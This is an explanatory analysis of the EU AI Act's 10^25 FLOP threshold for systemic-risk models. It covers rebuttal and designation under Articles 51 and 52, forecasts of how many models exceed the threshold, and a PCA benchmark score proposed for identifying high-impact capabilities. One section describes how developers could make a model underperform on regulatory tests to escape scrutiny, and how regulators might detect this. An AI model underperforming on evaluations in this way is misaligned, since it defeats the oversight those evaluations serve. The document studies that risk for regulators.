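OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it doesn't show whether extra compute or better methods caused the fall. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would settle the matter. If extra compute caused the fall, the new models lie further above the legal thresholds, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP still has about the same prediction error as before. If better methods caused it, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 predicts text better than one trained with the same compute a year earlier, and the threshold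 now represents a higher level of ability.

Anthropic disclosed that some of its record-setting models stayed below 10^26, which suggests that better methods account for at least part of the progress. Nesov guesses that improvements to pre-training in 2026 had the same effect as using about three times as much compute. That is about a year's progress at Ho and colleagues' average rate, so even a large one-off advance can fit the long-run trend.

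Capability did not track loss in either period. While OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, its models kept improving on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI scores o3 (April 2025) at 147, GPT-5 (August) at 150 and GPT-5.2 Pro (December) at 155. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, measured capability did not accelerate to the same extent, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why. Inferring capability from compute depends on how compute relates to loss and how loss relates to capability, and both relationships have shifted within three years.

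### Is any other early measure better?

Heim and Koessler anticipated much of this. They wrote that better algorithms would gradually weaken the link between a given amount of training compute and a given level of risk, and that regulators should add other metrics if scaling laws ceased to hold. Their main defence of using compute is that the measures that track risk more closely are harder to produce or come too late to serve as a first filter.

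They also consider effective compute, which adjusts the raw total for efficiency gains. If a developer's methods are three times as efficient as those of a reference year, 10^25 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^25. The threshold would then mean the same thing over time again, but only if the regulator knows the factor of three. The gap between Ho and colleagues' estimates and those of Patel and Han shows how uncertain such a factor is even for published methods, and companies keep their best methods secret.

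Loss is a newer candidate, and Pachocki suggests it as a basis for limits that developers would share. It reflects the effects of better algorithms and data, which raw compute does not measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A threshold based on loss would therefore treat GPT-4o and o3 as roughly equal and rank GPT-4.5 above both.

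A limit on perplexity would also be harder to check from outside than a limit on compute. Companies use different tokens and test data, so their published figures are not comparable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set, but they are more worried about manipulation. A capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler versions might require inspecting the training data and methods, which a cloud company doesn't need to see to confirm a customer's use of chips.

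Compute is therefore still the most practical early measure, as its defenders say, but this justifies only a limited use of it. A regulator can reasonably ask the companies with the largest training runs to report them and test the resulting models, because Epoch AI still expects new capabilities to appear where companies use the most compute. But the fact that other measures are worse does not show that a model above a particular compute threshold is highly capable, or that one below it is not.

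Epoch AI warns that even this limited use could fail if the operations the law counts contribute less and less to models' capabilities. It suggests research into better compute metrics, more use of capability tests, and rules for particular applications or whole organisations. Rules for organisations would avoid several of the problems above, because they would cover a large developer however it divided its compute between pre-training, reasoning training and teaching smaller models.

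## The EU's 10^25 presumption and how it can be rebutted or revised

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is highly capable, and leaves it to the provider to argue otherwise. The European Commission has to make the case for putting a model trained with less compute in the Act's upper tier. The Commission can also change the figure, but it had apparently not done so by late 2026, three years after negotiators agreed on it.

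### From the figure to a classification

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if suitable technical tools and methods show that it has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have these capabilities without such an evaluation.

On this wording, a model that matches the most advanced ones after training with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP also belongs in the tier, and its provider has to notify the Commission. But the article specifies no benchmark or score, so a provider whose model is below the compute threshold can easily conclude that it does not qualify. The Commission could make this capability test usable by adding benchmarks, under the same power that lets it change the threshold.

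### Rebutting the presumption

Article 52 sets out the procedure for rebutting the presumption. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may submit with the notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the arguments do not convince the Commission, it rejects them and the model stays in the upper tier. The article sets no deadline for this decision.

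The provider submits its arguments with the notification, which for a large run may be due before training starts, when there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues concede that a provider would find it difficult to show the absence of risk then, and suggest that it could compare the planned model with existing ones of similar design or function. That may work when the provider reuses a familiar training method, but it is much less convincing for a new one, which may produce abilities that earlier models of the same size lacked.

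It is also unclear what the provider has to disprove. Compute creates a presumption about capabilities, but Article 52 requires arguments about risk. Under a literal reading, showing that a high-compute model turned out mediocre would not be enough. However, the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities can't present it. A provider can therefore argue that its model is much less capable than the leading ones, or that it is highly capable but presents no systemic risk for some reason particular to it.

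A video generator such as OpenAI's Sora would be a good candidate for rebuttal. It probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but it can do far fewer things than a leading language model. Rebuttal is harder for an old language model. GPT-4 is no longer among the most advanced models, as it was in 2023, but that is because newer models have surpassed it, not because of its "specific characteristics". Article 52 provides for later reassessment only where the Commission designated the model. A model that entered the tier by exceeding 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to stay there even after it stops meeting the definition.

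### Designating a model below the figure

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement of the Act. It can also designate a model with systemic risks if it learns of one that the provider failed to notify. Recital 111 describes these individual decisions as a complement to the threshold, for models with equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission has to make an overall assessment of the criteria in Annex XIII:

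- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training
- the types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability, including autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks and access to tools
- the model's impact on the internal market due to its reach
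- the number of registered end users

The annex does not rank or weight the criteria, and they can conflict. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and performed about as well as the leading models of early 2025 on mathematics, but its training took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its parameter count (the first criterion) and benchmark results (the fifth) would favour designation, while its training compute (the third) would count against it. Since designation is meant to catch models that the compute threshold misses, giving the third criterion much weight would make little sense.

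The mention of biological sequences suggests that legislators were also thinking of specialised dangers. However, a model that can only handle biology is not general-purpose, so the Commission cannot designate it.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. Being overtaken by newer models could count as a new reason, so a designated model may be able to leave the tier in a way that a model above 10^25 FLOP cannot. The Commission must publish and update a list of all models in the tier, while protecting trade secrets.

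### Reach as a criterion

Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market due to its reach if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. This presumption covers only one of seven criteria, so the Commission must still weigh the others and decide whether the model belongs in the upper tier. By contrast, a model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP is in the upper tier unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

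Reach is worth considering because a fault in a model that thousands of companies build products on can disrupt all of them at once, even if the model is less capable than its rivals. Article 51 seems to allow the Commission to consider reach, since it can designate a model for an equivalent "impact" as well as for equivalent capabilities. But systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so it is doubtful whether reach alone could justify a designation. It is safer to read reach as strengthening a case that also rests on the model's capabilities. One of the JRC's six studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), is about this criterion.

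Counting registered users works best for models available only through the provider's own service. Anyone can download the parameters of DeepSeek's R1 and run it on their own computers without registering, so the count may be lowest for the models that are hardest to withdraw. Providers also learn how many people use a model only after releasing it, which is too late for duties that concern training. Recital 111 still allows future thresholds to reflect the number of users, so the Commission could, for instance, set a lower compute threshold for very widely used models.

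### A relative definition with a fixed number

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced" models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold does not rise with it. The threshold was consistent with this standard in 2023, when a widely used dataset of notable models contained only four above 10^25 FLOP, all among the most advanced of their time.

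Article 51(3) addresses the problem by requiring the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which lets it change non-essential parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The article gives two examples of developments that may call for a change: algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because developers use more compute as it becomes cheaper, and training runs that were once exceptional become ordinary.

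The conflict is large. Suppose that the Commission wanted to update a threshold of 10^25 FLOP from December 2023 to December 2026. If it wanted to keep pace with the largest training runs, and their compute had grown 4.5-fold a year, the new figure would be

10^25 × 4.5^3 ≈ 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

If it wanted the threshold to indicate the same level of ability as before, and the compute needed for that level had halved every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the new figure would be

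10^25 ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The first result is about 2,000 times the second. Both extrapolate average rates that may not have held, but better estimates would hardly close a gap that large. The second result is only four times the 10^23 FLOP that indicates a general-purpose model, so much of the lower tier would move into the upper one.

The Act supports both approaches. Its definition is relative, which suggests that the threshold should follow the frontier. But its purpose is to reduce systemic risks, and a model that could help an attacker break into a power company in 2024 does not become harmless because a better one exists in 2026.

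Erben and colleagues argue that a given model may become less dangerous as society adapts. For example, software companies can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that an older model could exploit. This would justify raising the threshold over time, but it is hard to measure how far a society has adapted, and some defences take years to build. As a more practical indicator, Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator consider the threshold too low if safety evaluations of the covered models consistently find little risk, although this depends on the quality of the evaluations.

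They also want the threshold to cover as many models as the regulator can examine properly. This is a strong practical argument for raising it, but Article 51(3) refers to the state of the art, not the AI Office's workload. The Commission would probably have to justify an increase by citing growth in training compute, even if its real concern were a staff shortage.

### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

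Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it believes took less but may have reached that level. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 must be considerably higher.

Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch often inferred training compute from benchmark scores, which is somewhat circular because the EU uses compute to estimate ability. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the true 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

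Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on a single assumption. The start-up Inflection reported training Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Epoch AI still includes Inflection-2.5 in its database of models above the threshold, because it outperformed Inflection-2, which took 10^25. That is a reasonable guess for a database, but a regulator should have stronger evidence before imposing a fine.

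The list also differs from the set of models whose developers have duties under the Act. Some of the models may not be on the EU market, and one, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch AI listed it. The 33 models come from only 12 developers, with 19 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This makes the regulator's task easier, because a company can use much of the same security and incident reporting for all its models. Testing is harder to reuse, since each new model may have new abilities.

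### Forecasts to 2028

The most detailed forecast is Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They project that the total compute available for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that developers use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research experiments and to running models for users.

Kumar and Manning next divide the training compute between large and small models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90% of all training compute in the dataset, and models between ten and 100 times smaller than the largest accounted for about 9%. They assume that this pattern continues and that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's total. Their simulation then draws models at random from each size range until that range's share of the compute is used up.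 They run it 1,000 times.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three columns of figures count all models released by the end of the year. The last counts only that year's new models within a factor of ten of the largest one.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models near the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
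| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

On the median forecast, 22 models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so a fixed threshold adds more work every year.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within its 90% intervals. They had built the model using data from those same years, so this test is weaker than one on new data. Their figures also leave out models that are not notable enough for the dataset, which matters little for the largest models but more for those that have fallen far behind. They also caution that the Act may apply to companies that modify a model, which would raise the count, and that it does not cover models available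 only outside the EU, which would lower it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar results by a different calculation. It predicts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts rely on the same dataset, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Erben and colleagues' intervals for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide to help an office much in deciding how many people to hire.

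### The case for 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP to focus scrutiny on roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In mid-2025 the new threshold would have covered fewer. Only two models on Epoch AI's list have estimates above it, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although eight others have no estimate. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above the threshold grows from seven at the end of 2025 to 24 a year later and 47 by the end of 2027, so the threshold would cover the intended number of models for only about a year.

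This is why the recommendation includes a review twice a year. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it roughly doubles every six months, so each review might have to double the threshold. The reviewers would consider how many models the current threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Because a training run takes two to six months, Erben and colleagues suggest publishing the expected range of future thresholds, so that a change does not surprise a company partway through a run. They acknowledge that companies could time their projects or announcements to influence a scheduled review.

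The study's main text leans towards a more flexible option, a permanent expert body that follows the market continuously and can propose a change at any time. Such a body could react to a sudden breakthrough, and its staff would build up knowledge that a periodic committee lacks, but companies would be less certain about when the threshold might change. The two proposals are compatible, and the study's summary combines them.

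Developments in 2025 and 2026 have weakened the case for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues had warned that compute thresholds would stop working if companies kept reusing the same base models and improved them with later training that took little compute, but they saw no sign of this at the time. OpenAI's o3 looks like such a sign, because it was far more capable than GPT-4o despite a similar loss after pre-training. However, reasoning training has since come to use more compute, and that compute counts toward the legal threshold. The record-setting Claude models of 2026 that were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are a more direct problem, because the upper tier is meant for models like them.

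The Commission could still designate such models one by one, as Erben and colleagues point out, but the burden of argument would shift. Under a 10^25 threshold, the provider of a harmless model has to argue for an exemption, whereas under a 10^26 threshold the Commission has to assemble the evidence against each dangerous model that falls below it, and the provider holds most of that evidence. An office with few staff may find it easier to reject weak rebuttals than to prepare well-supported designations. A higher threshold would save the AI Office work only if few models below it needed attention.

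Kumar and Manning mention another option: keep the wide scope, but lighten the duties for models that pose less risk and give the regulator more staff. This fits the evidence better than raising the threshold tenfold. However, the Commission can't make all of these changes under Article 51(3), which covers the thresholds but not the duties that follow from them.

### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

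A threshold could also move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would bring it closer to the Act's relative definition. Kumar and Manning predict that the number of new models meeting this threshold would stay at about 15 a year between 2025 and 2028, a steady workload that would appeal to a regulator.

The forecast numbers are steady largely because they are based on the assumption that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models in the same way. The historical numbers varied more, from seven models in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023.

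The release of Grok-3 in February 2025 would have moved such a threshold abruptly. Until then, the highest estimate on Epoch AI's list was 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26, which would have raised the threshold ninefold to 4.6 × 10^25 and removed most competing companies' models from the upper tier. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, would have stayed in that tier, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much more capable model from 2025, would have been excluded because its estimate is 3.4 × 10^25.

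Kumar and Manning describe a version that would fix the threshold for three months at a time. That would give companies some notice, but many training runs last longer than three months. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the trend in the largest runs instead of to a single model, which would smooth out jumps like the one caused by Grok-3.

Neither version removes their other two objections. A leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run, and a threshold based on compute alone would still miss models that reach the same ability with less compute. It would even rise while such models became more common. An automatic rule therefore handles workload better than risk, and would need designation as a backstop as much as a fixed figure does.

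### The revision debate of 2026

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The top priority was an act on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The criteria for systemic risk were a low priority, though it was unclear whether this meant postponing them beyond 2026. Reviewing the threshold without those criteria would be incomplete, since they govern what happens to capable models below it.

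By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months, and saw a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules.

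Parliament and the Council kept the figure unchanged that summer when they amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25 and marks no amendment to Article 51 or Article 52. Recital 45 of the Omnibus lists three new powers to adopt delegated acts, none of which concerns compute. No change to the threshold appears to have followed in the autumn.

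The Omnibus affected the upper tier indirectly. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. It also widened the AI Office's exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on such models, which now includes systems made by a different company in the same group as the model's developer. Under Recital 29, the Commission should give the office adequate money and staff, including enough permanent employees with technical expertise, but the recital sets no number.

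*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's new powers let it demand access to the most advanced models, and that its evaluation unit had 36 people when those powers took effect. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, there will be 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year, or about two for each member of the unit. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

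## Scoring capability from a set of benchmarks

The EU AI Act does not name a technical tool for showing that a model has high-impact capabilities. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), one of the JRC studies, describes a possible tool that combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and compares it with a reference model's. The study leaves open whether this method would count as suitable under Article 51.

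### From four test results to one score

The study's worked example uses four public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, with ten possible answers each. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a mathematics test, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. The full proposal adds parts of two more benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, in which a model uses tools to repair software or build machine-learning systems.

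Hobbhahn and colleagues choose the weight of each test with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method for summarising a large table in a few numbers. Suppose there were only two tests. Each model would be a dot on a chart, and because models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, the dots would form a long, slanting cloud. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is a weighted sum of its two results. This sum spreads the models out more than any other weighted sum with weights of the same overall size. The calculation works the same way with four tests. The researchers interpret this sum, called the first principal component, as general capability.

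Before running PCA, they put the tests on a common scale, so that a test with widely scattered results does not dominate. The score is the sum, over all the tests, of

c × (x − m) / s,

where x is the model's result, m is the average result on that test, s is the spread of the results, and c is the weight that PCA gives the test. Since c, m and s are fixed once the regulator has its table of models, the formula simplifies to

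score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

The formula uses results as fractions, so 73.5% is entered as 0.735. An average model in the table scores zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because its results vary least between models, so each percentage point counts for more. Once the tests are on a common scale, their weights are almost equal, ranging from 23% of the total for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro.

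### Where the score and training compute disagree

For illustration, the study uses GPT-4o as the reference model, which sets the cut-off at 0.99.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | not published |
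| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives

3.27 × 0.551 + 2.60 × 0.763 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81.

The study's figure of 1.83 comes from weights with more decimal places. The same calculation gives 0.98 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for Llama. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore well above the line, almost entirely because of its science and mathematics results, and Llama is below it.

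Training compute leads to the opposite classification. Llama is above 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, while DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth as much compute and the presumption does not apply to it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B also scores above the line, at 1.11, but took only about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

The test results are better evidence here, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by what a model can do. They do not by themselves change either model's legal status. Meta could cite a low score when arguing that Llama does not belong in the upper tier, and the Commission could cite a high one when designating DeepSeek-V3.

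### Screening out weaker models

Hobbhahn and colleagues want to spare most developers the full set of tests, so they screen models in steps. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro gets no further tests. The others must score at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass take the remaining tests and receive a combined score. The percentages are illustrative.

Of the 33 models in the study's table, 14 reach 65% on MMLU-Pro, and 11 of these also meet the other two minimums. Nine of the 11 score at least as high as GPT-4o. The screening excludes no model that the formula would put above the line, and it removes Llama 3.1 405B because that model scores 35.9% on GPQA-diamond. The screening is riskier for a model that is mediocre at exam questions but good at long tasks with tools, since it would exclude that model before anyone tested it on such tasks.

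As a rule of thumb, each remaining benchmark should also cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days to set up and run. The study therefore suggests using 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

### Updates every six months

The regulator would review the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months. It would drop any benchmark that was saturated, with the best models scoring too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Under the study's criterion, a benchmark is saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. In 2025, the study described HumanEval as probably saturated and MMLU-Pro as probably close to it. The best models of late 2026 have probably saturated all four example tests.

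When the cut-off rises, older models can fall below it and leave the upper tier, in line with the Act's relative definition. With each update, new tests also change the weights and new models change the averages, so a score of 1.83 from one edition can't be compared with 1.83 from the next. The regulator would have to retest the reference model after each update, which might be impossible if its developer had withdrawn it.

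### Deliberate underperformance

A developer that wants to avoid the upper tier could train its model to do badly on the chosen tests, or test it carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. The testing instructions would also specify how to run each benchmark, such as averaging three runs on three of the four example tests. If the regulator got a much better score with the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's score would count.

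They also expect companies' reputations to discourage cheating, because customers read a low score as a sign of a weak model. But this deterrent is weakened because a company can advertise its model with other benchmarks, or with results from a more elaborate set-up than the regulator prescribes.

The screening makes cheating easier. If DeepSeek-V3 scored just 11.4 percentage points lower on MMLU-Pro, it would fall below 65% and avoid all further tests. Under the formula alone, the same drop would lower its score by only 0.3, leaving it far above the threshold. Secret test questions, which the study mentions as an option, would help most at the screening stage.

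### How stable the ranking is

The first principal component explains 69% of the variation in the 33 models' results, the second 18% and the third 6%. To test whether the ranking depends on small details, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random noise to the results, removed benchmarks and removed models. They compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that swap places. A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

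| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Noise of 10 points | 0.82 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

For noise of 10 points, the study gives two values, 0.72 and 0.82. A value of 0.72 is impossible with 33 models and no ties, so it is probably left over from an earlier version.

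The study's main text calls the method "clearly sufficiently robust", though the annex describes the tests as preliminary. The figures show that the overall order is stable. But most of the 528 possible pairs of the 33 models consist of a strong model and a much weaker one, which would hardly ever swap places. A regulator needs to know whether models near the cut-off stay on the same side of it.

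Mistral Large's classification is much less certain than DeepSeek-V3's. With the formula's weights, noise of 2.5 points on each test, the lowest level in the study, typically moves a model's score by about 0.13. Mistral Large scores 0.94, only 0.05 below GPT-4o, so this noise could move it across the cut-off. The 0.05 gap is equivalent to about three of GPQA-diamond's 198 questions. DeepSeek-V3 is 0.83 above the cut-off, so noise of this size would not change its classification.

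### Errors that the stability tests miss

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scores −2.66 and comes 31st out of 33, behind Llama 3.1 8B. It kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer, so it scored 7% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing would give 25%. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain this failure and warn that there may be others. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, probably had the same problem, since it solved 80% of the programming tasks but scored less than 3% on each of the other tests.

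The study filled in a few missing results with statistical estimates but did not mark them. The 73.3% listed for Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, on MATH-level-5 is probably one of these estimates. That score would put it ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview in mathematics, although it scores only 8% on MMLU-Pro.

Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table as a proof of concept, and a regulator would presumably run the tests more carefully. But the stability tests did not reveal these errors, because the same faulty results go into every version of the ranking and keep R1 near the bottom. A stable ranking shows that the method gives similar answers when its inputs change slightly, which is useful if a company challenges its classification. It does not show that the inputs are right or that the score measures capability. The errors would have serious consequences here, because R1 would fail the first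 screening step with 49.9% on MMLU-Pro and nobody would test it further.

### What the first component measures

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even when the subjects differ. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between those from the same category (0.79). Principal component analysis (PCA) will find a strong first component in any data like this, but that result does not explain why the scores are correlated.

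One possible explanation is model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) applied the JRC study's PCA method to models' results on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. The first component explained at least 73% of the variation in results, and in a typical case the number of parameters accounted for 53% of the differences between models' scores on that component. Kearns concludes that the method wrongly treats model size as a capability.

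If that is right, the regulator would be running expensive tests whose results partly duplicate the parameter count. However, larger models tend to be more capable, so a good measure of capability should also correlate with size. Size also doesn't fully explain the JRC's ranking, in which Qwen2.5-72B ranks above a Llama model more than five times as large. Kearns built an alternative that separates size from capability. It predicted results on unseen tasks with a lower average error (1.16 instead of 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

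Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for why models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with all tasks, or many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same benchmark results. Epoch AI also found a weaker second component in the scores, on which Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest because they were good at tasks with tools but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for separate abilities.

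The difference matters for risk. If there is one underlying ability, high scores on science questions and programming also suggest ability in untested fields. If the abilities are separate, a developer could make a model much better at one dangerous task without changing the combined score. In the *ADELE technical blog*, the ADeLe Team extends its criticism of factor analysis to PCA, arguing that such methods poorly predict how models will do on new tests. The team also considers it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three abilities and that their abilities are very uneven.

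### Why the reference model is a policy choice

Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the authority that enforces the Act. They used GPT-4o for data from February 2025 and wrote that by July, OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Nine of the 33 models qualify with GPT-4o as the reference, but only two do with o1-preview, and DeepSeek-V3 no longer qualifies.

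As with the cognitive test of generality, the data can't determine where the cut-off should be. The study suggests putting it between the least capable of "the most advanced" models and the most capable model outside that group. But the regulator has to decide which models belong to that group before it can set the cut-off. The formula can then apply that decision consistently to new models.

The weights matter less than the choice of reference model. A plain average of the four results gives GPT-4o 63.8%, DeepSeek-V3 71.5% and Llama 59.3%, and the same nine models qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend equal weights if the regulator wants the simplest reasonable method. This is probably better for a legal test, since companies and courts could check it without understanding PCA.

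### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keeps a single scale when the tests change, a problem the JRC study leaves open. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original method. Its data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but include results for fewer than one in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because people rarely run old tests on new models or the hardest tests on old ones. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from the available results, without filling in the missing ones.

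The formula comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

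Models tested on several benchmarks link the old benchmarks to the new ones. Suppose model A was tested only on an old benchmark, scoring 95%, and model B only on a new one, scoring 30%. Model C scored 80% on the old benchmark and 10% on the new one. With a slope of 1, the formula puts C 1.4 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3.6 units harder. A is 2.9 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and B is 2.7 above it, which makes A slightly more capable. Epoch AI makes all such comparisons at once.

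Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four usable benchmark results to get a score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o was less capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a cut-off at GPT-4o's level would be more than 40 points below that record.

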